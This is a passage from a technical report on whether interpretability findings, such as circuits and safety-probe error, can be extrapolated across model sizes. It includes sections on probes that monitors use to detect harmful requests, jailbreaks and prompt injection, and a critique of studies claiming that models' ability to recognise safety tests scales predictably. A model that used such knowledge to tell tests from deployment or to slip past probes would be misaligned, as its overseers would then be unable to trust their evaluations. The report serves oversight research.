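Hanna and Ameisen tested the same ability at five Qwen3 sizes. The model must choose between *a* and *an* before it names a profession or an object. Their test has 353 descriptions that call for *a* and 105 that call for *an*. All five models get at least 80% of the *a* cases right, which is easy because *a* is far more common. The trend for *an* has a sharp bend. Accuracy is zero for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, which always answer *a*, then rises smoothly through the 4B and 8B models and exceeds 80% only at 14B.

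A line fitted to the two models below 4B, both at zero, would be flat and would forecast zero at 14B and at every other size. A line drawn from the 1.7B model (zero) to the 14B model (at least 0.8) also fails, because it passes 1 by about 24B and a share cannot exceed 1. The real curve has to be some kind of S, and we know where its steep part lies only because Hanna and Ameisen measured models on both sides of it.

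The model size at which planning appears also depends on the task, and three tests on the same model family give three different results. In the second test, the prompt describes five dogs, of which four leave, and the model must continue with *is* rather than *are*. The 4B model scores just below chance on the *is* cases, and the 8B model scores perfectly. In the third test, which is in Spanish, the model must choose between *el* and *la*. Recall of *la* improves with size but never exceeds 0.6.

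The results also depend on which version of each model is tested. Most come from models that Alibaba had further trained to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen repeated two of the tests on the base models, which lack that training. The base models were somewhat better at *an*, but none up to 14B reached high recall of *is*. A study of base models alone would therefore have found no success on the *is* task at any of these sizes.

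In this case, measuring the model's internals would have given slightly earlier warning than its answers. With transcoders of the same width at every size, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word (such as *accountant*) in the circuits of the 4B and 8B models, which often fail. On the *an* cases, the 4B and 8B models had many of these features active when they answered correctly and notably fewer when they did not, while the 14B model had many either way. Setting the features to zero made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made it more likely.

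A researcher could thus have seen an unfinished mechanism in the 4B model and guessed that it would improve, but not from the two smallest models alone, where planning features are rarely active. Even when small models fail, they can get the arithmetic right, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb.

The Qwen3 series suggests a forecast about longer-range planning that another model already contradicts. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and asked for the second. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so these features help determine the rhyme in advance. But the words leading up to the rhyme did not become any better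 suited to the new one, so the models plan for a sound without building the line towards a particular word.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, does build a line of verse toward a planned rhyme. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the model activates a feature for *rabbit* early and writes a second line that leads up to that word. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the model's size, and its training differs from Qwen3's, so it can't serve as a sixth data point. Still, a forecast for closed models based on the lack of such planning at five Qwen3 sizes would have been wrong.

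### Memory circuits that peak at 4B

A third study measured how much a circuit matters to the model's answer and found that this rose with model size and then fell. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined models used with software that stores facts about a user between conversations. The software calls the model three times: to extract facts (Write), to decide whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact (Manage), and to answer a question from the stored facts (Read). The study covered Qwen3 models at 0.6B, 4B, 8B and 14B, mainly with prompts from mem0, an open-source memory system.

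For each call and each model, they traced 200 feature circuits and picked the ten features that recurred most often. They switched these features off on held-out prompts and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred answer changed, then did the same with ten random features from the same layers. The causal gap is the difference between the two changes. A gap near zero means that the circuit's features matter no more than random ones. The last column extends the line through the two smallest models to 14B.

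| Call | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B | Line from 0.6B and 4B, at 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.224 | 0.351 | 1.15 |
| Manage | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.172 | 0.048 | 0.52 |
| Read | 0.012 | 0.374 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.61 |

Every forecast is too high, by a factor of more than three for Write and more than ten for Manage. The Write forecast is also impossible, because the gap cannot exceed 1. The target model is only 3.5 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

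Mao and colleagues suspected that ten features capture less of the computation in a larger model, and tested this for Write by varying the number of features from five to 100. Beyond ten features, the gap at 4B stays between 0.697 and 0.729. At 8B it rises from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with 100, and at 14B it reaches 0.426 with 50. They conclude that larger models spread the computation over more features instead of losing the circuit. The test partly supports this, but even with 100 features the gap at 4B is about twice the gap at 8B. Oddly, the 8B gap is also below the 14B gap at every number of features tested.

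Mao and colleagues fixed the size of the circuit and saw its effect shrink in larger models, while Tigges and colleagues fixed the effect and saw the circuit grow. If larger models spread a task more widely, that would explain both results. Anyone forecasting either quantity has to decide in advance which one to hold fixed, because the direction of the trend may depend on that choice.

Mao and colleagues give bootstrap intervals, such as 0.131 to 0.318 for Write at 8B, but they resampled prompts, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. They also traced circuits only on prompts that each model handled correctly, so the prompts for a 0.6B model differ from those for a 14B model and are probably easier.

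The tool built from these circuits shows the same rise and fall. When the software gives a wrong answer, the tool switches off the features for each call in turn and identifies the call whose features matter most as the cause. It identified the right call in 57.1% of failures at 4B, 76.2% at 8B and 70.4% at 14B. A line through the first two values, plotted against log model size, would have given 92% at 14B.

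### How much a circuit varies within one model

Scatter around a size trend depends partly on how repeatable each circuit is. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. To score a connection on one prompt, a researcher replaces its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt and records the change in the output:

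score = output with the replaced activation − output with the original activation.

Researchers use the prompts they have to estimate each connection's average score over all prompts of that kind, then keep the connections that score highest.

Because the list is cut off at some point, small errors in the scores can change which connections are in the circuit. Suppose a connection's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of σ. With 70 prompts, the number Tigges and colleagues used for John and Mary, the average has a standard error of 0.12σ. A connection with a true average 0.1σ above the cut-off gets into the circuit in about 80% of samples, and one 0.1σ below gets in about 20%. If a model has hundreds of borderline connections, two samples of prompts will give visibly different circuits.

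Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each have an index of 0.67 if they share 80 connections and 0.33 if they share 50.

Méloux and colleagues looked for the sources of this variation in GPT-2 small, a 1B Llama 3.2 model and its instruction-tuned version, on three of the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues used. For GPT-2 small they computed the scores exactly, which takes many runs of the model per connection, and the scores still varied greatly between prompts. Faster methods that estimate the scores from gradients, like the one Tigges and colleagues used, add further error.

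They then repeated the whole search on 100 resampled sets of prompts, reworded the prompts, changed the corruption method, and swapped the mean for the median. Nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits. When they varied several choices at once for the later-year task, no method gave consistently similar results. With only two model sizes, each from a different family, they could not determine whether the instability grows with size. Tigges and colleagues found a hint that it may not, since the set of nodes in a circuit changed less between checkpoints in their larger models.

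Two circuits can share half their connections and still be equally large, so low overlap does not necessarily spoil a trend in circuit size. Choices that change the number of connections are a bigger concern for forecasting, and Makou and colleagues found several besides the threshold. Prompts made of rare words gave systematically larger circuits than prompts made of common ones, and the search method mattered even more. At the circuit sizes that ACDC found, EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Tigges and colleagues had used, recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in models above 160M parameters, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG would need a larger circuit to match ACDC's faithfulness. However, Makou and colleagues acknowledge that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods.

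The definition of faithfulness can also vary. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each node in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The same circuit might therefore have a faithfulness of 0.9 in one paper and 0.5 in another, so published values cannot be pooled into a longer size series unless their definitions match.

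A choice that multiplies circuit size by the same factor in every model leaves the slope unchanged. Only variation in that factor between sizes adds to the scatter, but even modest scatter makes the forecast very imprecise. For the six Pythia sizes with circuits, the half-width of the 95% interval at one trillion parameters is 7.4 times the residual scatter on a log scale. If circuit size follows a power law and the measurements typically stray from it by a factor of 1.4, the interval runs from one twelfth of the forecast to twelve times the forecast.

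### Different circuits can share one mechanism

If circuits are this unstable, the mechanisms researchers infer from them might be too. Makou and colleagues tested this by sorting Pythia's vocabulary into bands by how often each word occurs in the training text, then drawing the tokens for a copying task from one band at a time. The task is the same for every band, because the model only has to repeat what it saw. They tested five models on four bands and a mixed control, with three fresh sets of prompts for each combination, which gave them 75 circuits.

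The circuits for different bands had different connections, but two further tests by Makou and colleagues suggest that the models handle rare and common words by the same route. Comparing only the circuits' structure would have suggested separate routes. In the first test, a circuit found on one band also worked on the others, and the connections that seemed special to one band improved accuracy on all of them. A core of connections that appeared in the circuits for most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. In the second test, swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands did not change the model's behavior.

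Because this result is negative, the researchers also checked that the method can detect a difference when there is one. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue means the model should copy from the prompt, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Simple ablations had shown that six of these models use separate components for the two rules, and the circuit search found the separation in both structure and function. The smallest accuracy advantage that the transfer test could reliably detect ranged from 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The test would also miss specialisation in individual features or at particular token positions.

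According to Makou and colleagues, a search algorithm picks one of many subgraphs that do the same job. If they are right, the number of connections in that subgraph depends partly on the algorithm. They recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. The number of connections kept might be a better quantity to plot against model size. Their five sizes would be enough for a first try, although the 70M model was only 30% to 67% accurate on the copying task. The extraction took about 736 hours of GPU time, and larger models would take longer.

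### Whether the same algorithm recurs

The claim about algorithms has better support across a series of model sizes than in a single model. Tigges and colleagues worked out how the Pythia models solve the task with John and Mary. Some heads detect that *John* occurs twice and pass this information to S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from *John*. Name-mover heads then attend to *Mary* and copy it to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the score of *John*.

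To check whether a model uses this algorithm, they measured the effect of disrupting the heads they had identified for each step, then divided it by the effect of disrupting all the heads that could affect that step. The ratio was above 70% for the final step and generally above 50% for the others. This held at five sizes, from 160M to 2.8B parameters, and throughout training once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads dropped out and others replaced them.

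The circuits differ in some details. The larger models have duplicate-token heads, one of the two kinds that detect the repetition, but the 160M model does not. Copy suppression heads improve the answer in Pythia, although they made it worse in GPT-2 small, where researchers first described this circuit. Tigges and colleagues assigned a head to a role if it scored above 10% on a test for that role, and they concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary. A ratio of 50% is also consistent with a second route through heads that they did not classify.

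Expecting the same algorithm in a much larger model is still extrapolation. If each new size independently had a 45% chance of using a different algorithm, five agreements out of five would still happen about 5% of the time. The five models also share one architecture and one training text, so they are not independent. Tigges and colleagues note in their limitations that they could not tell whether the result is specific to Pythia. They also think it very possible that harder tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow more kinds of solution, would show other trends. The planning results from Qwen3 are consistent with that possibility.

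Some evidence outside Pythia supports recurrence across families. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for multi-step factual questions look similar in the 2B Gemma 2 model and in the far larger Claude. Mao and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma 3 models of 1B and 4B. As in Qwen3, the Manage circuit already mattered in the smallest model (a gap of 0.27), while the Write and Read circuits mattered only at 4B. They attribute this order to the number of options, because Manage chooses among four actions and the other two calls produce open-ended text.

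The order held across model families, but the size of the gap was less consistent. At 4B, the gap for Write was 0.29 in Gemma 3 and 0.697 in Qwen3. The order did not hold with prompts from a second memory system, A-MEM, where the Write circuit already mattered in the 0.6B Qwen3 model. A-MEM asks for structured keywords and tags at the Write step, which may be easier to produce. Mao and colleagues therefore claim the order only for mem0.

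In the Pythia models, the trend in learning speed also reverses just above the sizes included in the circuit search. Tigges and colleagues tracked how quickly each model learned to answer correctly on the task with John and Mary. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned faster than the 160M model, but the learning curves of the 6.9B and 12B models looked more like that of the 160M model. A researcher extrapolating from the smaller sizes would have expected these two models to learn at least as quickly as the 410M to 2.8B models. The circuit search left them out, so the data don't show whether they learned the same algorithm as the smaller models.

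## Trends in probe accuracy across model sizes

Probes take little compute, so their trends cover more model sizes than circuit trends, and researchers can leave the larger models out of the fit and check a forecast against them. Wu and Wei did this for the error of safety probes, and their power law passed most of the checks within one model family. But its slope varies widely between families, and the evidence is far weaker for a similar law describing models' ability to recognise that they are being tested.

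### Probe error in seven Qwen2.5 models

A team that monitors a language model with probes has to train new ones on labelled examples whenever the model changes. Wu and Wei asked whether the team could predict a new probe's error from the model's size and the number of labels.

Public safety datasets were not suitable for testing whether probe accuracy changes with model size. A classifier that sees only which words and word pairs a text contains was trained on 14 of these datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. The CC++ probe described below, trained on a 7B model, already had a median AUROC of 0.90 after 32 labelled examples. When the wording reveals the label, every model does well, which leaves little room for a size trend.

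The six datasets consist of minimal pairs, which are two texts that share every word except those that decide the label. The first contains true and false statements, such as a pair about Bruce Darnell's military service. In the second, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe has to detect when the claim is false. In the third, the probe has to judge whether some content breaks a given policy clause. The fourth pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. The fifth places such requests inside jailbreak prompts, and the sixth places them inside data that an agent reads. Each dataset has up to a million training examples and 36,000 test examples.

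Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, three of Ministral 3 and two of Olmo 3. The simpler probe reads one layer at the last token. The other, called CC++, reads all layers at every token and scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. On the 7B Qwen2.5 model, CC++ has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many as the simpler probe. They trained each probe on ten label counts, from 32 to a million, with three random seeds. The seed determines which examples the probe is trained on and, for CC++, their order, but it does not change the language model, so every size in the trend comes from a single pretraining run.

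On the true and false statements, with a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. Least squares on the logarithms gives

E(N) = 0.147 · N^(−0.216),

with N in billions of parameters. The exponent α is thus 0.22 after rounding, with a standard error of 0.02, and each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.86. R² is 0.94, and no model's error is more than 0.012 from the curve.

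A second law describes what happens with fewer labels. Every learning curve starts at an error of 0.5 and falls towards the floor E(N). Wu and Wei tried six standard functions for the share of that distance still to cover and settled on

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is a constant, 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The curve is halfway to its floor at D = B/√N labels. When they fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B, with a slope of −0.51 (standard error 0.15) on logarithmic axes, and they rounded that to the square root. The law misses the 70 measurements by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst. The simpler probe approaches its floor more gradually and needs one more constant.

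The label law implies that a size trend fitted to a probe trained on a modest dataset depends on the number of labels. The errors calculated from the formula at 0.5B and 72B give an average exponent of 0.18 with 1,000 labels, 0.26 with 10,000 and 0.22 with unlimited labels. With 32 labels, nearly every model is close to chance and there is hardly any slope. Two teams could measure the same models on the same task and find different slopes because one had ten times the labels.

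### How the forecasts did on held-out models

For the main test, Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the smallest models of a family, using at least three, and predicted the error of the next larger model. They counted a prediction as close if it was within 0.02 of the measured error.

| Method | Predictions within 0.02 |
|---|---|
| Power law | 72% |
| Straight line through the two largest fitted models | 54% |
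| Straight line through all fitted models | 46% |

Both straight lines relate the error itself to log size. The power law came within 0.05 in 97% of cases. On Qwen2.5, it did so in 7 of 12 cases when fitted to three models and in 10 of 12 when fitted to six.

The 72 predictions cover only six target models (7B to 72B in Qwen2.5, the 9B Qwen3.5 and the 31B Gemma 4), each forecast for two probes and six tasks. If one of these models was trained unusually well or badly, that would affect twelve predictions. Ministral 3 and Olmo 3 have too few sizes to be included. Each target is also only 1.9 to 2.6 times the size of the largest model in its fit, and the error changes little over that range. Wu and Wei therefore compare the law with a baseline that repeats the last measured error. The law came within 25% of the measurement in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline. The 95% confidence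 interval for the difference is 8 to 39 percentage points.

In an appendix, Wu and Wei report a longer test that deserves more attention than the headline figure. They fitted the law to only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict all four larger ones, for 11 combinations of probe and task.

| Target | Size ÷ largest fitted model | Law within 0.02 | Repeated 3B error within 0.02 |
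|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 4.8 | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 24 | 73% | 18% |

The power law did as well at 24 times the fitted size as at 2.5 times. Going from 72B to one trillion parameters is a factor of 14, so the test extrapolated further, in relative terms, than a forecast for a trillion-parameter model would have to. This is good evidence that the error of these probes follows a power law within Qwen2.5. However, one team trained all the sizes in that family, and the test doesn't show whether another company's models lie on the same curve. The results were worse over whole learning curves, where 39% of the predictions for 32B and 72B were within 0.02, compared with 9% for the repeated error.

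A fixed tolerance of 0.02 also becomes easier to meet as probes improve. If a probe's true error is 0.03, a forecast of 0.05 would count as close even though it is 67% too high.

The laws were also useful for planning. In 45 cases where either more labels or a larger model was clearly cheaper, choosing by the laws gave the cheaper option 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the best alternative rule. The laws also predicted that CC++ would overtake the simpler probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and the measured crossover was at 9,100. When Wu and Wei replaced the probe error with the share of harmful texts missed at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%, which is closer to what a monitoring team cares about, the same formulas fitted about as well.

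### Extending the Qwen2.5 law beyond 72B

Wu and Wei tested no models larger than 72B, so the forecasts in the next table are this report's calculations from their published constants. An R² of 0.94 with this slope implies a residual scatter of about 0.046 in base-10 logarithms, or 11%. The range around each forecast is the prediction interval for a straight-line fit with that scatter.

| Target size | Forecast error | 95% prediction interval |
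|---|---|---|
| 720B | 0.035 | 0.024 to 0.054 |
| 1T | 0.033 | 0.022 to 0.051 |
| 7.2T | 0.022 | 0.013 to 0.036 |

The upper end at 720B is just below the 0.056 measured at 72B, so the seven points are barely enough to show that a model ten times larger would have a better probe. They do show this for a model a hundred times larger, if the power law holds that far and the model resembles a scaled-up Qwen2.5.

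Wu and Wei print much narrower intervals. Their 90% interval for α, 0.205 to 0.225, comes from resampling the three probe seeds, and they state that it reflects only the spread between seeds. The standard error of 0.02, which comes from the scatter of the seven models around the line, gives an interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.26. Using the printed interval as the uncertainty of the size trend would understate that uncertainty by a factor of four.

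An error floor that no increase in model size or labels could remove would matter more as the forecast errors shrink. Wu and Wei fitted two formulas that allow such a floor and estimated it at zero on five of the six tasks and at no more than 0.002 on the sixth. The uncertainty is wider than these estimates suggest, since for prompt injection the floor's interval under one formula reaches 0.033, which is above the 0.027 error that the law without a floor forecasts at 720B.

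Wrong labels in the test set would alone create such a floor. Suppose a share f of the labels in each class is wrong and the probe is perfect. A randomly drawn positive then outranks a randomly drawn negative if both labels are right, which has probability (1 − f)². The two tie if exactly one label is wrong, which has probability 2f(1 − f), and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1 − f)² + f(1 − f) = 1 − f, so the measured error is f. Labels that are 98% correct would give a perfect probe an error of 0.02 at any model size. For general harm, where the error falls fastest, the law's forecast at 7.2T is 0.0014, and it seems unlikely that 99.86% of those labels are right. The policy-violation labels mix human votes, listed categories and language model judgements, and Wu and Wei suspect this is why their law fits that task least well.

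### The slope differs between families

The same law fits the other four families about as closely, with different constants. The last three columns are calculated from the published constants.

| Family | Sizes | α | Error after a hundredfold increase, as a multiple | Error at 10B | Error at 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.216 | 0.37 | 0.089 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.405 | 0.15 | 0.052 | 0.008 |
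| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.335 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 0.104 | 0.62 | 0.084 | 0.052 |
| Olmo 3 | 2 | 0.174 | 0.45 | 0.102 | 0.046 |

Each doubling of model size multiplies the probe error by between 0.76 (Qwen3.5) and 0.93 (Ministral 3). The five curves are within a factor of two of one another at 10B parameters but differ by a factor of more than six at one trillion, a wider spread than the prediction interval for Qwen2.5 (0.022 to 0.051). A forecast of a closed model's probe error therefore depends on which row the model is assumed to resemble, and an interval around any single row does not include the uncertainty in that choice.

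Olmo 3 has only two sizes, so its line fits by construction and cannot show whether the family follows a power law at all.

To check how much of the spread is real and how much comes from short series, Wu and Wei fitted every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes as if it were a separate family.

| Sizes in the run | Largest ÷ smallest | Lowest α | Highest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
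| 3 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 9.5 to 15 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 21 to 30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

When three model sizes from one family are used to extrapolate, the forecast error of a hundredfold larger model can be 0.63 or 0.27 times the original, depending on which three are chosen. The flat slopes of Ministral 3 and Olmo 3 are within the range that Qwen2.5 produces over a similarly short span, so these families may not be flatter than Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have steeper slopes than any Qwen2.5 run of comparable span, which suggests a real difference between families.

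The difference for Gemma 4 may come from how model size is measured. Wu and Wei count all parameters in the loaded model, including the per-layer embedding tables of the two smallest Gemma 4 models. If we instead use those two models' effective sizes of 2.3B and 4.5B and hold the errors at their fitted values, α drops from 0.335 to about 0.22, the Qwen2.5 value. The three Ministral 3 models share a 24B parent, which could well give them similar activations and so a flat probe trend, but nobody has tested that.

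α depends as much on the task as on the model family. On Qwen2.5, it ranges from 0.16 for policy violation to 0.41 for general harm. Across all 30 combinations of task and family, it ranges from 0.04 to 0.63 for CC++ and from 0.05 to 1.1 for the simpler probe. The error falls with model size in all 60 fits. This is the paper's most dependable finding, and it could support a forecast of the direction alone.

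### Deployed models differ from the fitted ones

The fits use base models, but a deployed monitor reads a model that has had further training. Wu and Wei ran the simpler probe on the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. At 100,000 labels the tuned models had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of their base versions, and α was 0.30 instead of 0.27. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the tuned models' error in all 56 measurements. The average overestimate was 0.084, which is larger than any of the forecast errors at one trillion in the family table.

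Probe error also depends on training length. Wu and Wei probed partly trained copies of Olmo 3. The 7B model's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.111 in the released version. The 32B model's error fell from 0.103 at the end of the first stage to 0.072 in the released version. Based on the slope of this probe's error against model size on Olmo 3, training after the first stage lowered the error about as much as making the model 3 to 3.5 times larger would have. This is a rare estimate of the size of the omitted-variable problem, though it covers only one model family and one task.

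They also offer the first evidence on how to place a mixture-of-experts model on the size axis. The Qwen3.5 model with 35B total and 3B active parameters had an error of 0.044. The line through the dense Qwen3.5 models predicts an error of 0.028 at the total count and 0.089 at the active count. On that line, an error of 0.044 corresponds to a dense model of about 13B. The same calculation puts Gemma 4's 26B model, which has 4B active parameters, at about 15B. If other models sat at similar points between their two counts, Kimi K2.6, with one trillion total and 32B active parameters, would have about the same probe error as a dense model of roughly 260B to 380B. That estimate rests on only two models, and Wu and Wei leave open which count belongs in the law.

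### The claimed law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a safety test from ordinary use. A model with this ability might behave better in the test, which would make the results misleading. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that evaluation awareness increases with model size as a power law, and claim that the law "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models".

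At every layer of a model, they separately averaged the activations over prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest deployment, from a set of 203, and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then projected the activations for 400 labeled prompts from a second dataset onto that direction and computed the AUROC. Finally, they kept each model's best layer and plotted how far its AUROC is from 0.5.

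The paper gives no exponent, constant, R² or interval for the power law. Its figure shows points with a smoothed trend line. Without an exponent, readers cannot make or check the promised forecast from the paper. A rising power law must also stop holding at some model size, because the quantity it describes cannot exceed 0.5.

Taking the distance from 0.5 also hides the direction of the effect. An AUROC of 0.30 means that the probe usually ranks deployment prompts above test prompts, which is the wrong order, but it scores 0.20, the same as an AUROC of 0.70. A probe direction that reverses between the two datasets has not transferred, yet it counts as awareness on this scale.

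The abstract mentions 15 models from four families. The text lists ten.

| Family | Sizes listed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 2 |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 3.6B, 14B | 2 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | 1 |

The total would reach 15 if five Qwen2.5 models were counted, but the paper mentions only "several" and leaves them out of the main analysis. Gemma 3 is the only family with more than two sizes, so only its trend could show curvature or scatter. Chaudhary and colleagues describe its largest model, the 27B, as an outlier with a layer pattern unlike the rest of the family.

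The study excluded Qwen2.5 because its awareness patterns were anomalous and because other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen evaluation datasets in training. Contamination is a reasonable concern in a study of whether models recognise tests, but the appendix also states that the Qwen models do not show the expected increase with size and that their best layers are in unusual places. The main text compares Gemma 3 27B, whose best layer is the third, with Qwen2.5 32B, whose best layer is the second, and suggests a common cause, yet the Gemma model stayed in the trend. The abstract of the forum post *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights* is in the future tense and names Qwen and Llama as the families the project would study. If the family with the widest choice of sizes is excluded after its results are known, agreement among the remaining families is weak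 evidence for a general law.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the closest thing to a replication, reaches a different conclusion about Qwen. It uses the same two datasets on 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where probes are most accurate moves from late in small models to early in large ones. The two Llama 3.2 models don't show this, but they are too close in size to be strong evidence against the trend. Size could then explain an early peak in the 32B Qwen2.5 and 27B Gemma 3 models, without any need to assume contamination.

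It is also unclear what these probes detect. One entry in the set of 203 is a multiple-choice question with options A and B, a layout that is common in tests and rare in chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated layout from context in an 8B Llama 3.1 model and concluded that probe accuracy may reflect the layout. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which summarises work by Devbunova, a paired design that breaks the link between layout and context does recover a real signal of context. Probes may therefore be able to detect context, but a size trend from the older kind of probe could reflect how well models encode multiple-choice formatting. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that formatting affected the scores of a single model. They ran the 20B GPT-OSS model with three chat templates, which mark where a user's turn begins and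 ends, and its peak score was substantially higher with the default template.

### How picking the best layer tilts a trend

Larger models have more layers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 24 and the largest has 80, so a researcher who reports only the best layer's probe accuracy takes the maximum of 24 numbers for one and 80 for the other. The maximum of 80 noisy numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of 24, so the trend slopes upwards even if size has no effect.

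The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the probe directions carry no information at all, and that the 400 test prompts divide evenly into two classes. The AUROC of one layer then scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((200 + 200 + 1) / (12 · 200 · 200)) = 0.029.

If L layers were independent, the median of the largest distance from 0.5 would be the distance m that each layer stays within with probability 0.5^(1/L). This is 2.19 standard deviations, or 0.063, for 24 layers and 2.63 standard deviations, or 0.076, for 80 layers. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, but this hardly changes the increase from 24 to 80 layers. With one independent value per four layers, the medians are 0.046 and 0.061.

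A tilt of 0.013 to 0.015 would matter little if the true effect were large, but the sample of 400 prompts is only one source of noise. The probe's direction is also an estimate, from about 200 prompts, and may not suit the second dataset at every layer. If AUROC varied between layers with a standard deviation of 0.10 for these reasons, the best of 24 layers would typically be 0.22 from chance and the best of 80 layers 0.26. Plotted against log model size, that difference would look like a modest scaling trend. Counting both sides of 0.5 adds to the problem, because a layer can then stand out by scoring either far above or far below chance.

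Choosing the layer on half of the labelled prompts and scoring it on the other half removes the bias and needs no extra models. Chaudhary and colleagues used the same 400 prompts for both. For their simpler probe, Wu and Wei limited the problem by choosing from the same five relative depths at every size (eight for Gemma 4), so larger models had no more candidate layers than smaller ones. On the truth task, the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through all seven Qwen2.5 models, so a fixed set of depths is reasonable there. It would be risky for evaluation awareness, because the best layer seems to move with size and a fixed depth would suit some sizes better than others.

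### A law for problem difficulty across 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, studied a much larger collection of 60 models. They trained probes on the models' activations to predict the difficulty ratings of 500 problems, and scored each probe by the rank correlation ρ between its predictions and the ratings. They fitted the power law 1 − ρ = C·N^(−α), the same form that Wu and Wei use.

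| Problems | Source of ratings | α | 1 − ρ after a hundredfold increase, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Human success rates | 0.045 | 0.81 |
| Competitive programming | Human success rates | 0.066 | 0.74 |
| School maths | Success rates of language models | 0.020 | 0.91 |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. Size explains 40% of the variation on competition maths and 12% on school maths. The slopes are shallow, so under this law a hundredfold increase in model size would raise ρ for the best maths probes from about 0.88 to about 0.90.

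Many of the 60 models share a pretraining run, so there are far fewer than 60 independent points. The 72B Qwen2.5 model, for example, appears in four versions (base, instruction-tuned and two for mathematics). Lugoloobi and Russell publish every score, so readers can examine a single series. The base Qwen2.5 models have the following values on competition maths.

| Size | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
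|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.843 | 0.848 | 0.838 | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.874 |

Fitting all six models gives an exponent of 0.046, in line with the whole collection. Fitting only the five smallest gives 0.014 and predicts 0.850 at 72B, where the measured value is 0.874, so nearly all of the trend comes from the largest model. With 500 problems, the sampling error of a correlation near 0.85 is about 0.012, as large as most of the differences in the row. The Qwen3 base models do not improve steadily with size, since the 4B model scores 0.868 and the 8B model 0.834.

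Lugoloobi and Russell also picked the best layer for each model, along with the best token position from up to the last 16. Searching over positions multiplies the number of attempts and makes the upward tilt larger than searching over layers alone. An exponent of 0.045 is small enough that selection could account for a noticeable part of it, but how much depends on the noise between layers, which they do not report.

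### A step and a plateau in Pythia

Probe accuracy does not always rise or fall steadily with model size. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a prompt that assigns a task word to each of several entities, adds distracting text, and asks for the task of one entity. Their probe predicts the correct word from the model's activations. With six entities, random guessing among the six words is correct 16.7% of the time.

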